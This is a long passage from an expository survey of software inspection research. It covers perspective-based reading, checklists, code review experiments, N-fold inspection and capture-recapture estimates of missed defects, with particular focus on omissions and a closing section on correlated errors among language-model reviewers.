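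### Whether the perspectives find different defects

Regnell and colleagues tested the assumption behind PBR directly at Lund University in 1998. Thirty fourth-year students each read one of the two generic documents from one perspective, with five students per combination. Those reading as users wrote use cases. Those reading as designers used structured analysis, a method that models a system as processes and the data that flows between them, and those reading as testers used equivalence partitioning.

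Regnell and colleagues found no significant difference between the perspectives in the share of defects found, the number found per hour, or which defects readers found. Readers found 24 defects in each document, 10 of which were found from all three perspectives. They concluded that using several perspectives may cover no more defects than using one.

With only 30 readers, the test could have missed a real difference, so the researchers simulated the test, giving each perspective a higher chance of finding one third of the defects than of finding the rest. The test reliably detected a difference between the two chances when it was larger than 30 percentage points, or 20 points if the higher chance was below 25 per cent. The researchers describe such differences as relatively small, but this seems generous, because the average student found 25 per cent of the defects. A 30-point difference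 around that average would mean finding 45 per cent of the defects in a perspective's own third and 15 per cent of the rest. At 35 and 20 per cent, the perspectives would still be usefully different, but the test could easily miss the difference.

Their published data also list which student found which defect, so teams can be compared more directly. Averaged over all possible teams of three, a team with one reader from each perspective would find 14.9 of the 29 defects in the cash machine document, and a team whose members all shared a perspective would find 14.4. On the garage document, both kinds of team would find 14.3 of the 30 defects. Mixing perspectives therefore added half a defect at most. On the cash machine document, three designers would find 16.6 defects, more than a mixed team.

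Other researchers have reported differences. Fabbri and colleagues considered the perspectives complementary because, in the first Brazilian replication, only two defects in the cash machine document were found from all three perspectives. But each perspective had only three readers, who typically found about four defects each, so their lists would have differed even if perspective had no effect. When the researchers combined the two replications, the number of defects found from all three perspectives rose to ten.

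*PBR vs. checklist* (2006) is harder to dismiss. It reports an experiment with N-fold inspection, in which several teams inspect the same document in parallel. Teams using PBR were significantly more effective than checklist teams and overlapped less in the defects they found. Readers who find more defects would normally overlap more, so the lower overlap suggests the perspectives directed them to different places. Meetings were also more important for the checklist teams, judging by the new defects found and the false ones eliminated there.

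In 2009, Robbins and Carver asked reviewers to think aloud as they read. Lahtinen reports that the reviewers found significantly more of the defects linked to their own perspective, and that they usually combined pieces of knowledge just before detecting a defect. The researchers assigned each defect to a perspective only after reviewers had found it, which may have biased the assignments towards the expected result.

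These results are compatible if a perspective shifts a reader's attention only slightly. A careful classification could reveal the shift, but it would hardly change the coverage of a team of three. A slight shift does not explain why PBR readers do better at all. Construction may be what helps, since the Lund readers were all building something, but Lanubile found that active guidance had no advantage over focused checklists. Perhaps any narrower task helps, and the gain in the NASA experiment came partly because each reader had less to look for.

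### Adding up the evidence

The NASA and Brazilian experiments provide six comparisons of individual detection rates on requirements. PBR had a higher rate in five, by between 2 and 7.5 percentage points, and an equal rate in the sixth. A typical gain is around 3 points, and only one of the six comparisons was statistically significant. The effect is small but fairly consistent in direction, at least for one reader on a first or second attempt.

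Lahtinen instead counts five results in which PBR was significantly more effective than a traditional technique and two in which it wasn't. This makes the evidence look stronger than it is. At least two of the five favourable results concern program code. One of the unfavourable results, by Freimut and colleagues, compared how accurately reviewers' findings predict the total number of defects, so it is weak evidence of how many defects reviewers find. The count also ignores the size of each difference.

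### Objections and replies

Every favourable result on Lahtinen's list has an author who worked on the original experiment. One of those researchers also took part in the Kaiserslautern replication. Two, Basili and Shull, co-wrote the report on the Brazilian replications, although Brazilian researchers ran the sessions and trained the students. People who have developed a technique may teach it with more enthusiasm than the alternative, even if they analyse the results fairly. Basili and colleagues guarded against biased marking by having two people grade each review without knowing which technique the reader had used, but this doesn't prevent unequal teaching. The Lund researchers came from outside the original team and got the least favourable result, but they had no group without PBR, so they couldn't confirm or refute its advantage over other techniques.

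A related problem is that everyone at NASA, as in Brazil, used PBR second, and no control group used the usual technique on both days. Basili and colleagues, like Porter and colleagues, wanted to avoid carry-over from the new technique, and also wanted every volunteer to get the training. They argue that readers could learn little from the first generic document that would help with the second, and readers received no feedback between the two. Still, Basili and colleagues list a control group among the improvements they want, and without one nobody can tell how much of the gain came from practice.

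The first experiment on PBR used professionals, but later results from students may overstate PBR's benefits. In Shull's study, readers with low or medium experience did significantly better with PBR than with ad hoc reading, while highly experienced readers didn't. *The Impact of Background and Experience on Software Inspections* (Carver, 2003) describes earlier indications that overly detailed instructions reduced the number of defects that experienced inspectors found, while inexperienced inspectors needed more detail. PBR will probably help a team of senior analysts less than a team of recent graduates.

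Planting defects is a particular problem for omissions. A researcher plants one by removing something from the document, and other passages may still refer to it. Nobody ever thought of the jam, so no other passage refers to it. The Lund researchers also counted any reported defect that wasn't on the original list as a false alarm, to keep their results comparable with earlier ones, and they accept that a few of these may have been real. A student who noticed a real omission that wasn't on the list would have received no credit for it. This affects both techniques, so it needn't bias the comparison between them, but it makes the detection rates a poor guide to omissions that nobody planted.

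The evidence on time is contradictory. Shull's readers were significantly less productive with PBR than with ad hoc reading, but the Brazilian students found 3.9 defects an hour with PBR and 3.0 with the checklist. That difference was significant when the researchers combined both replications. At Lund, students with no time limit took between 88 minutes and just over five hours to read about 16 pages. Lahtinen points out that a project might reuse the test cases or design outlines, so not all of the time counts as review time. That depends on whether they are good enough to reuse, which none of these experiments measured.

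Finally, some readers don't follow the procedure. Basili and colleagues argue that this makes PBR look weaker than it is, because some of the reviews they counted as PBR actually used the usual technique. Sivert Sørumgård tested whether more detailed instructions would help, with 48 participants in Trondheim in 1997. Readers given the more detailed instructions spent significantly longer on the documents, reported fewer potential defects, and had no higher a detection rate than readers given the original ones.

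## Reading techniques applied to code and code changes

Inspectors of a design or program usually have a specification to check it against, but this helps them find omissions only if they work from the specification to the design or code. Suppose the programmer forgot the sixth rule, which restores the balance after a jam, when writing the `withdraw` function. A reader who goes through the function and looks up the rule behind each line will not notice the omission, because every line that is there has a rule. A reader who goes through the rules and looks for the code that implements each one will find that rule 6 has none. This second reader has checked that the function is complete, but only against the rules in the specification, which may itself be incomplete.

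### Perspective-based reading of C code

Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (1999), in *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading*, adapted PBR to program code and compared it with a checklist at Bosch Telecom in Germany. They ran the experiment three times, each time with 20 professional developers. The six modules came from working products and ranged from 375 to 915 lines. An author or experienced developer planted defects of the kind that testing usually finds, and the final lists had 8 to 16 defects per module. All readers also received a specification, which the researchers treated as free of defects.

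The readers worked alone, and the researchers then combined their findings in teams of two. In a PBR team, one reader was a code analyst, who followed these steps:

1. Draw a call graph, which shows which function calls which.
2. Start with the functions that call no others. Work out the purpose of each by stepwise reading, as Basili and Selby's code readers did, and write it down.
3. Compare this description with the comments and the specification.

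The other reader, a tester, drew the same graph and wrote test cases to cover every branch and loop. The tester then worked out by hand what the code would do in each case and compared the result with the specification.

Most of these steps start from the code. For `withdraw`, the tester could cover every branch without considering a jam. The analyst would write an accurate description of the function and might find that it agrees with the first five rules. But the analyst's scenario also includes checking whether the specification describes any operations that the code doesn't implement. To do that, the analyst has to start from the rules, and will reach rule 6.

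The checklist had 27 questions, organised by where to look: data usage, computation, comparison, control flow, interfaces and memory. The specification wasn't on this list, so PBR readers had more explicit instructions to use it, as well as different perspectives.

Teams found more defects with PBR in all three runs. The gains below follow from the reported effect sizes and standard deviations:

| Run | Average reading time, checklist | Average reading time, PBR | Gain in team detection rate with PBR |
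|---|---|---|---|
| First | 115 minutes | 146 minutes | 13 points |
| Second | 119 minutes | 133 minutes | 9 points |
| Third | 168 minutes | 151 minutes | 15 points |

The gain in the second run could be chance, but the combined result is highly significant. PBR teams also spent less time per defect in every run. Half the developers used PBR first and half used it second, so practice is a less likely explanation than it was at NASA and in Brazil. But Laitenberger had worked on the NASA experiment, so this isn't independent confirmation. The researchers also don't give a separate detection rate for omissions, so the whole gain could have come from finding more wrong statements.

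### Omissions that no perspective covers

Laitenberger and colleagues used a simple model to examine the usual explanation for PBR, which is that different perspectives reduce the overlap between readers. In the model, a PBR reader finds a defect with probability $P_{high}$ if it belongs to their own perspective and $P_{low}$ if it belongs to their partner's. A checklist reader finds any defect with probability $P$. If readers work independently, a PBR pair finds more defects than a checklist pair when

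$$1-(1-P_{high})(1-P_{low}) > 1-(1-P)^2$$

If $P = 0.5$, a checklist pair finds 75 per cent of the defects. With $P_{high} = 0.8$ and $P_{low} = 0.46$, a PBR pair finds 89 per cent, even though its members overlap more than the checklist readers do. With $P_{high} = 0.6$ and $P_{low} = 0.1$, the overlap almost disappears but the pair finds only 64 per cent, so low overlap doesn't explain why a team does well.

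The model assumes that every defect belongs to one of the two perspectives, but an omission may belong to neither. With $P_{high} = 0.8$ and $P_{low} = 0.12$, a PBR pair finds 82 per cent of the defects the model covers. If both readers have only the low probability of finding an omission, the pair finds it 23 per cent of the time, far less often than the checklist pair. These probabilities are invented, but any team that divides up the reading without making someone responsible for completeness runs this risk.

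### Design diagrams

In *An Experimental Comparison of Reading Techniques for Defect Detection*, Laitenberger, Atkinson and colleagues (1999) applied PBR to designs in the Unified Modelling Language (UML), a standard notation for software diagrams. Eighteen practitioners on a course, who had never taken part in an inspection, inspected designs for an online quiz and a sales system, each with about 20 defects. They checked the designs against earlier analysis diagrams, which they were told to trust.

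The designer took each class (a type of object) in the analysis diagrams, looked for it in the design, and compared the names, attributes and methods. If the analysis for a cash machine had a class for the dispenser and the design didn't, the designer would notice immediately. The tester wrote test cases for each operation and traced them through the design. The implementer checked that the diagrams contained everything a programmer would need.

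Teams of three found an average of 58 per cent of the defects with PBR and 43 per cent with a checklist, a significant difference. Including the meeting, they spent 56 minutes per defect with PBR and 132 with the checklist. This checklist also included instructions to compare the design with the analysis and questions about missing items such as input parameters, so the gain is harder to explain by access to the reference alone than it was at Bosch. However, the experiment was small and again has no separate figure for omissions.

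A larger experiment at Osaka University gave the opposite result for teams. In *An Experimental Comparison of Checklist-Based Reading and Perspective-Based Reading*, Sabaliauskaite, Matsukawa and colleagues asked 59 third-year students to inspect UML designs for a hospital or a seminar organiser, each with 15 planted defects. The average detection rates were similar, at 69 per cent with PBR and 70 per cent with a checklist.

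The two percentages almost certainly have different denominators, because checklist readers inspected every diagram while PBR readers inspected only those assigned to their perspective. Checklist readers took 63 minutes at about 6 minutes per defect, so they found about 10 defects. PBR readers took an average of 51 minutes at about 10 minutes per defect, so they typically found about 5, only a third of the 15. The 69 per cent must therefore refer to defects in the diagrams that each PBR reader received.

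Simulated teams of three did better with the checklist in about 98 per cent of the comparisons for the seminar system and nearly all of those for the hospital system, probably because every checklist team had read each diagram three times. The experiment mainly shows the disadvantage of giving each reader only part of the material.

That disadvantage may be especially large for omissions, because a reader who has only some of the diagrams can't know whether a missing item is in one of the others. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues grouped omissions with superfluous information as "syntactic" defects and repeated the comparisons without that group. The share of comparisons in which the checklist teams had a significant advantage fell from about 71 per cent to under 1 per cent on the hospital system, but only from 14 to 12 per cent on the seminar system. This evidence is weak, because removing defects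 makes significance harder to reach and the comparisons use the same few readers repeatedly.

### Following use cases and test cases

In usage-based reading, someone else prepares the use cases, and the reviewer follows them through the design. Rainer and Pedersen (2004), in *A partial replication of Thelin et al.'s usage-based reading experiment*, describe the procedure:

1. Before the inspection, actual or potential users rank the use cases by importance.
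2. The reviewer reads the requirements and the design to get to know the system.
3. The reviewer takes the most important use case and checks that the design supports each step.
4. The reviewer records any faults and continues down the list until everything has been checked or time runs out.

One of their use cases, in which a taxi driver transports a customer, includes variants, such as one where the customer doesn't appear and the car must become available again. A reviewer who follows this variant will notice if the design has no way to make the car available. A variant for jammed notes would expose the missing rule in the same way, but only if whoever prepared the use cases had thought of it.

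In 2003, Thomas Thelin, Per Runeson and Claes Wohlin reported an experiment in which 23 master's students inspected the design of a taxi management system. Students who used usage-based reading, which guides reviewers with use cases, were more effective and efficient than checklist readers at finding the faults that mattered most to users. Rainer and Pedersen had seven students in Oslo inspect the same design, but without a checklist group. The average student found 41 per cent of the 38 faults, including 42 per cent of the most important class and 36 per cent of the least important, a small difference for a method designed to direct attention to important faults. Both experiments classified faults by importance, so neither shows whether use cases helped with omissions.

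Test-case-driven inspection uses only the tester's perspective from PBR and assigns it to a real tester. In *Test-case Driven versus Checklist-based Inspections of Software Requirements*, Fogelström and Gorschek describe an inspection by a product manager and a test engineer. The manager selects the requirements, and the engineer writes high-level test cases for them and records any defects this exposes. The two agree on corrections, the manager makes them, and the engineer updates the test cases. Developers and testers can then reuse the test cases, which saves some of the effort.

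In their experiment, 21 master's students looked for faults in requirements, not code. The documents described a cash machine and an online shop and had 36 faults in total, 19 of which were missing requirements or missing data. The students were more effective at finding major faults with test cases than with a checklist, even though eight of the nine checklist questions targeted the same types of fault. However, every student used test cases on the cash machine and the checklist on the shop, so the advantage could come from the document instead of the technique.

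The idea can also work for code if the test cases come from the specification, unlike the Bosch tester's, which came from the branches in the code. For rule 6, a tester would start with a balance of 100, request 40, assume a jam and expect a final balance of 100. Tracing this case through `withdraw` gives 60, which exposes the omission.

### What ordinary code review finds

Reviewers of a code change have less information than any of these readers, because a diff does not show which lines are missing. Two studies of everyday review suggest that missing functionality is a small part of what reviewers report.

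Mika Mäntylä and Casper Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified 388 defects from nine industrial reviews and 371 from 23 student reviews. About 75 per cent had no effect on the visible behaviour of the software. They made the code harder to understand or change, for example through a confusing name. Missing functions and missing checks belong to the remaining quarter, along with wrong logic and other functional defects. Reviewers' reports of missing behaviour must therefore have been well under a quarter of the total. (A missing comment is also an omission, but it belongs with the 75 per cent.)

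Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, studied code review at Microsoft. Developers and managers most often gave finding defects as the reason for reviewing. But when the researchers classified 570 review comments, only about one in seven concerned a defect, and most of those concerned small logical problems such as a wrong condition. Developers said the hardest part of reviewing was understanding the change and its context. This difficulty makes omissions especially hard to find, since a reviewer who doesn't know what a change is for is unlikely to notice that part of it is missing.

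Neither study shows how many omissions the reviewers missed. A low share of omissions among the findings could mean that the changes had few omissions or that reviewers rarely noticed them. Measuring the detection rate requires changes with known defects.

### Controlled experiments on changes

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Larissa Braz and colleagues (2021) used improper input validation, a defect that often consists of a missing check. The `withdraw` function, for example, doesn't check that the amount is positive. If somebody asks to withdraw −40 from a balance of 100, the amount isn't greater than the balance, so the function subtracts −40 and the balance rises to 140.

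In their online experiment, 146 participants reviewed a change that contained a vulnerability of this kind. The researchers then warned those who had missed it that the code had a vulnerability and asked them to look again. Many found it on the second attempt, but 60 participants (41 per cent) never did. Participants did better when the code made a possible attack easy to see. The warning probably helped, but a second look might have helped too, and the experiment can't fully separate the two effects.

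A second experiment, *Less is More* (Braz et al., 2022), provides a better test. It compared 150 participants who reviewed code with different instructions. Asking reviewers to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist did not significantly improve detection further, even when the researchers had tailored it to the change and its vulnerabilities. Vulnerabilities include wrong code as well as missing checks, so the eightfold increase doesn't measure detection of omissions alone.

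Reviewers can also read the tests first, as a possible guide to what the code should do. In *Test-Driven Code Review* (2019), Davide Spadini and colleagues compared reading orders in an experiment with 93 developers. Those who started with the tests found the same proportion of defects in the production code as the others. They found more defects in the tests but fewer maintainability problems in the production code. For omissions, the lack of improvement in finding production defects is unsurprising, because the author of a change often writes its tests too. A programmer who didn't think of jams when writing `withdraw` probably didn't write a test for them either.

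Showing reviewers a specific example of a defect may help more. *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini et al., 2020) describes an experiment with 85 developers in which some reviewers saw an existing comment about a bug. When the bug was of a type that reviewers don't normally consider, they were more likely to find another of that type. They were no less likely to find other types of bug.

In *Do Explicit Review Strategies Improve Code Review Performance?*, Pavlína Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues (2022) tested whether reviewers benefit from being told how to proceed. They compared ad hoc review, a checklist, and a guided checklist that divided the work into steps and left out irrelevant material. The guided checklist was more helpful in a simple review, and the ordinary checklist was more helpful in a complex one. Overall, they found no strong relationship between guidance and performance. Most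 participants had little or no reviewing experience, so guidance might work differently for experts.

### Instructions and procedures

The experiments on code changes suggest that, for missing checks, most of the benefit came from telling reviewers what to look for. Braz and colleagues found that one instruction produced a large improvement and that adding a checklist produced no clear further gain. This agrees with Lanubile's finding that focused checklists worked about as well as active guidance. The exact share of the benefit that came from the instruction is unknown, because none of these experiments gave reviewers the same instruction about omissions with and without a procedure for finding them.

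A short instruction can work for security because experienced programmers already know many of the checks that code should have, and the instruction reminds them to use that knowledge. It would help much less with rule 6, because a reviewer can't know what the bank wants after a jam without reading the bank's specification. For omissions like this, the most promising step is to go through the specification one rule at a time. The design readers and the Bosch analysts both did some version of this and their teams found more defects, but nobody has shown how much this step contributed. Trying it on a small change takes little effort, since the reviewer only has to list what the task requires before opening the diff and then find the code for each item.

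## Parallel inspections and estimates of undetected defects

Even a careful reviewer misses some defects, so a project can have several people inspect the same document separately. Their combined list will be longer than any one reviewer's, and the overlap between the lists gives some indication of how many defects they all missed. Both benefits shrink if the reviewers tend to miss the same defects, which is a particular concern with omissions.

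### Several teams, one document

In N-fold inspection, N small teams inspect the same requirements document without contact with each other, and one moderator merges their lists of defects and removes the duplicates. Johnny Martin and W. T. Tsai proposed this method in 1990 in *N-Fold inspection*. The teams are small because in a large meeting a few people do the work while the rest only attend.

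In the railway experiment by Schneider and colleagues, the average team found 35.1 per cent of the planted faults, and all nine teams together found 77.8 per cent, according to Kantorowitz and colleagues. Each team spent 18 person-hours (three students for six hours). An average team therefore found about 2 per cent of the faults per person-hour, and the other eight teams, over 144 person-hours, added about 0.3 percentage points per person-hour.

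Kantorowitz and colleagues got similar curves from much shorter documents. Seven teams of final-year students found 83 per cent of the faults in the costume shop document, and eight teams found 76 per cent in the missile launcher document. Students with only a year of study started lower, at 20 to 23 per cent for one team, and reached about 60 per cent with seven or eight. More time didn't seem to substitute for more teams, since final-year students given 20 minutes for the costume shop document did about as well as those given 40.

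To predict the gain from each added team, the researchers lined up the faults from easiest to hardest. A team finds the easiest with probability P, and the probability falls in a straight line until it reaches zero. The faults beyond that point are ones that no team of this kind would ever find, so the share before it, c, is a ceiling. A fault that one team finds with probability p escapes j independent teams with probability (1 − p)^j. Averaging over a long list of faults gives

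$$\text{share found by } j \text{ teams} = c\left[1 - \frac{1-(1-P)^{\,j+1}}{P\,(j+1)}\right]$$

With P set at 0.9 and c at 0.8 for final-year students, the model predicts that one team finds 36 per cent of the faults, two find 50, three find 58 and nine find 71. The second team adds 14 points and the ninth adds 1. These predictions are too low for the later teams. The nine railway teams found more than 71 per cent, and the costume shop teams exceeded the supposed ceiling of 80. The shape of the curve is probably more useful than the exact numbers.

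### One team or two at Bell Laboratories

A merged list can't be shorter than the lists that went into it, so an N-fold experiment always shows some gain. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) tested the idea more rigorously on a real project. Developers at Lucent Technologies were writing a compiler of more than 55,000 lines for the people who maintained the company's telephone switches. Over 18 months, the researchers randomly assigned each piece of code to one or two teams of one, two or four reviewers. For code with two teams, the researchers also varied whether the author repaired the defects found by the first team before the second team started.

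In 88 inspections, neither the size nor the number of teams significantly affected how many defects the reviewers found. Repairing defects between the two inspections didn't help either, and it slowed the process so much that the researchers stopped doing it. They concluded that one small team was most efficient.

Two teams of two have the same number of readers as one team of four, so comparing them tests only how the readers are organised, and the result conflicts less directly with the N-fold results than it seems to. The pieces of code also differed a lot. A second analysis, *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997), found that the code's author, the reviewers and the code itself explained much more of the variation in defects found than the organisation of the inspection did. The main result held after adjustment for these factors,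 but a moderate gain from a second team could still have been hard to see.

Another difficulty in the experiment was that nobody knew how many defects each piece of code contained. The researchers tried to estimate this from the overlap between reviewers' findings but gave up, partly because reviewers often found completely different defects. They compared defects per thousand lines instead, on the doubtful assumption that all the code was equally defective.

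### The two-reviewer estimate

The method they tried, capture-recapture, comes from biology. To estimate the number of animals in a wood, biologists catch some, mark and release them, and later catch a second sample. If a third of the second sample has marks, they infer that they marked about a third of all the animals.

With defects, the first reviewer's list does the marking. Suppose the document has N defects, the first reviewer finds n₁, the second finds n₂, and m are on both lists. If the first reviewer found the same share of the second reviewer's defects as of all defects, then

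$$\frac{m}{n_2} = \frac{n_1}{N} \qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If two reviewers find 20 and 15 defects, and 10 of these are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together they have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different defects, so 5 appear to remain. Multiplying the number only the first reviewer found by the number only the second found, then dividing by the number both found, gives the same result directly (10 × 5 / 10 = 5).

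The result is sensitive to m. With 9 shared defects instead of 10, about 7 appear to remain undetected, and with 11, about 3. If the reviewers find no defects in common, as often happened at Lucent, the formula gives no estimate.

Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, trace the idea in software to Mills, who in 1972 proposed planting artificial defects before testing and seeing what share of them the tester found. Planted defects tend to be easier to find than real ones, which makes the program look cleaner than it is. Comparing two people's findings avoids planting anything, but it requires other assumptions:

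- The document doesn't change between the two readings.
- The reviewers work separately. If they talk, they share more defects and the estimate is too low.
- All defects are equally easy for a given reviewer to find. One reviewer may be better than the other.
- Whoever compares the lists removes false reports and recognises when two reports describe the same defect.

The last assumption is hard to meet for omissions. One reviewer may report the missing rule about jams under rule 4, where the bank subtracts the money, and another under rule 5, where the machine prints the receipt. If the moderator fails to match two such pairs in the example above, m drops from 10 to 8 and the estimate rises from 30 to 37.5. Briand and colleagues used data in which two people had gone through the lists to merge such duplicates.

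### Models for unequal reviewers and defects

Statisticians have relaxed the assumption about equal difficulty. Briand and colleagues compare four models, whose names come from biology:

| Model | Reviewers can differ in ability | Defects can differ in difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| M0 | No | No |
| Mt | Yes | No |
| Mh | No | Yes |
| Mth | Yes | Yes |

The two-reviewer formula is an estimator for model Mt. Model Mh has two common estimators, the jackknife of Burnham and Overton and an estimator by Anne Chao. Both use the number of reviewers who found each defect. Let k be the number of reviewers, D the number of different defects they found, f₁ the number that exactly one reviewer found, and f₂ the number that exactly two found.

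The jackknife asks how much shorter the merged list would be with one reviewer fewer. Leaving out a reviewer loses the defects that only this person found, which is f₁/k on average. If the shortfall from the true total shrinks in proportion to 1/k as reviewers join, the simplest version of the estimator is

$$\hat N = kD - (k-1)\left(D - \frac{f_1}{k}\right) = D + \frac{k-1}{k}\,f_1$$

Chao's estimator uses the ratio between defects found once and defects found twice:

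$$\hat N = D + \frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2}$$

Suppose four reviewers find 30 different defects, 12 of them found by only one reviewer and 6 by exactly two. The jackknife estimates a total of 30 + ¾ × 12 = 39, and Chao's estimator gives 30 + 144/12 = 42. Easy defects that three or four reviewers found count only towards the 30, so they don't lower the estimate of undetected defects as they do in the two-reviewer formula. When defects differ in difficulty, however, Chao's formula estimates a minimum for the total.

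None of the four models fits a team whose members look for different things. Even Mth assumes that a good reviewer is better at finding every kind of defect. Perspective-based reading (PBR) is meant to reduce overlap. If it works, the reviewers find few of the same defects, and the estimate rises even though the inspection has improved.

### Why omissions mislead the estimate

Suppose a document has 20 visible defects, each of which a reviewer finds with probability 0.8, and 20 omissions, each of which a reviewer finds with probability 0.1. Two reviewers of equal ability read it separately. On average:

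| | Visible defects | Omissions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the document | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Found by each reviewer | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| Found by both | 12.8 | 0.2 | 13 |
| Found by at least one | 19.2 | 3.8 | 23 |
| Remaining | 0.8 | 16.2 | 17 |

The estimate is 18 × 18 / 13, or about 25. Together the reviewers have found 23 defects, so they would conclude that about 2 remain, when in fact 17 do, nearly all of them omissions. The overlap is large because both reviewers found the easy defects, and a larger overlap lowers the formula's estimate of how many defects remain.

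The size of this error has a simple form. If detection probabilities have mean p̄ and standard deviation σ across the defects, and the two reviewers are equally able, then the estimate is roughly

$$\hat N \approx \frac{N}{1 + (\sigma/\bar p)^2}$$

Unequal difficulty can therefore only push the estimate down. In the example, p̄ is 0.45 and σ is 0.35, which turns 40 into 25.

The example is deliberately extreme. Basili and Selby's code readers found similar shares of the omissions and the other faults, so the small difference between the two rates would hardly have affected their estimates. The Brazilian students who read the cash machine requirements with a checklist found 4.4 per cent of the omissions and 11.4 per cent of the other defects. By the formula, this gap alone would make the estimate about 13 per cent too low, and differences in difficulty within each class would lower it further.

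More reviewers and a better estimator help only partly. If four people read the document with 20 visible defects and 20 omissions, they find about 27 of the 40 defects. From the average counts, both the jackknife and Chao's estimator give a total of about 32, so about 5 defects appear to remain when the true number is 13.

In a 1993 simulation, Vander Wiel and Votta found that grouping defects into classes of similar difficulty improved the estimates, which suggests estimating omissions separately. In the example, two reviewers find 2 omissions each and share 0.2 on average, and 2 × 2 / 0.2 gives exactly 20. But in about 82 per cent of such inspections the reviewers would have no omissions in common, and the formula would give no answer because it would have to divide by zero. Even then, four omissions with no overlap would be a warning that there may be many more.

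No estimator can count omissions that every reviewer is certain to miss. If none of the reviewers knows that dispensers jam, the missing rule for handling a jam doesn't affect their lists of defects or the overlap between them. The methods estimate how many defects similar reviewers could eventually find, which may be well below the number in the document.

### Tests against known totals

Eick and colleagues, who introduced capture-recapture to software inspections in the early 1990s, had no documents with a known number of defects, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. The inspectors generally thought so. Their agreement is weak support for the estimates, because an inspector who hasn't thought of an omission will also leave it out when judging whether an estimate is plausible.

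Briand and colleagues used better data, from the NASA experiments on PBR. They took only the reviews with the laboratory's usual technique, which covered eight versions of the documents with 15 to 29 known defects each. From the six to eight people who had read each version they formed every possible team of a given size, applied six estimators, and compared the results with the true totals. These are the median errors for small teams:

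| Estimator | Two reviewers | Three reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| M0, maximum likelihood | −36% | −28% |
| Mt, maximum likelihood | −45% | −34% |
| Mh, jackknife | −52% | −28% |

With two reviewers, the jackknife typically underestimated the number of defects by half. Chao's estimators typically had smaller errors but were occasionally far off, and one estimate for a team of three was 15 times the true number. Briand and his colleagues considered an error of 20 per cent acceptable. They advised against using any of the models with fewer than four reviewers. For four or more, they recommended model Mh with the jackknife, provided the reviewers are experienced.

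Multiplying every estimate by a constant does not reliably correct the bias, because the bias differs between documents. It can also make the estimates more variable. If the jackknife is usually 52 per cent too low, doubling its estimates should usually bring them close to the truth, but it also quadruples their variance. When the researchers corrected each document's estimate with the median error from the other documents, estimates that had been far too low often stayed too low, and those that had been nearly right became too high.

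Håkan Petersson and colleagues (2004) reviewed the field in *Capture–recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. They found that most evaluations recommended the same model and estimator as Briand's, and that the field needed more experience of practical use. Evaluations need documents with a known number of defects, so the defects are usually planted. Walia and Carver (2008), in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, instead used requirements documents that students had written for a real course project, with the defects the students had made themselves.

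Briand and colleagues didn't analyse omissions separately, although the NASA researchers had labelled them. They also mention another study that used a method that takes less effort, in which inspectors guessed what share of the defects they had found. The median error of their guesses was zero. Individual guesses can still be far off, but a project with two reviewers may do better to ask them for an estimate than to calculate one.

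### Whether people miss the same defects

If each of nine teams independently had a 35 per cent chance of finding each fault, together they should find 98 per cent of the faults (1 − 0.65⁹). *Improving Software Reliability in Nuclear Power Plants via Diversity* (2025) compares this with the 78 per cent that the railway teams found, and attributes the shortfall to the students' similar training and their use of the same method.

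That may be part of the reason, but the calculation assumes that all faults are equally easy to find. The model by Kantorowitz and colleagues treats teams as completely independent and still predicts that nine of them will find only 71 per cent of faults, because some faults are hard for every team to find. A low combined detection rate therefore shows that adding similar teams won't find every fault, but not that one team's failure to find a given fault caused or predicted another's.

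The 2025 experiment tested whether more varied teams do better. Twenty-three engineering students at Ohio State University inspected requirements using two techniques, a checklist and RIMSM. In RIMSM, the inspector builds a model of the system from the requirements, and a tool runs the model through scenarios so the inspector can look for wrong behaviour. The researchers then combined individual results into simulated teams.

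Mixing computer science students with electrical engineers made no significant difference. Mixing techniques did. These are the average shares of defects that every member of a simulated team missed:

| Team and document | Checklist only | RIMSM only | Both techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, small documents | 15% | 5% | 3% |
| Two people, medium document | 50% | 26% | 22% |
| Four people, medium document | 32% | 15% | 4% |

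RIMSM was better at finding missing and superfluous information, and the checklist was better at finding incorrect information, so each partly compensated for the other's weaknesses. The statistical tests treat overlapping simulated teams as separate observations, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The researchers used capture-recapture to estimate the total number of defects in each document, so the totals may leave out omissions that hardly anyone notices.

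They also separated misses caused by lack of knowledge from lapses. They called a miss a lapse if the student had found another defect in the document, another in the same or a related function, and another of the same type. By this rough test, one group of checklist readers missed 39 per cent of the defects in small documents, 34 percentage points from lack of knowledge and 5 from lapses. A second reader with the same knowledge can catch a lapse, but to catch the other misses the team would need somebody who knows something different or works in a different way.

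### Whether language models count as independent reviewers

A project can add reviewers at little cost by running a language model on the same document several times. The runs usually differ a little, so they look like separate reviewers. Repeating them recovers defects the model missed by chance, but the overlap between runs measures only how consistent the model is. Suppose a document contains 20 visible defects and 20 omissions, and each run finds each visible defect with probability 0.8 but never finds an omission. Four runs will almost certainly find all 20 visible defects, most of them three or four times. Every estimator will then give a figure near zero for the remaining defects, although all 20 omissions are still undetected.

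Using models from different companies should help if the models miss different defects, but an experiment on programs gives a reason for caution. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and ran a million tests on each. Each version was very reliable, but several failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because different students had found the same parts of the problem difficult.

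Language models show a similar pattern on exam-style questions. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues measured how often models make the same mistakes, after allowing for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Large, accurate models had highly correlated errors even when from different companies.

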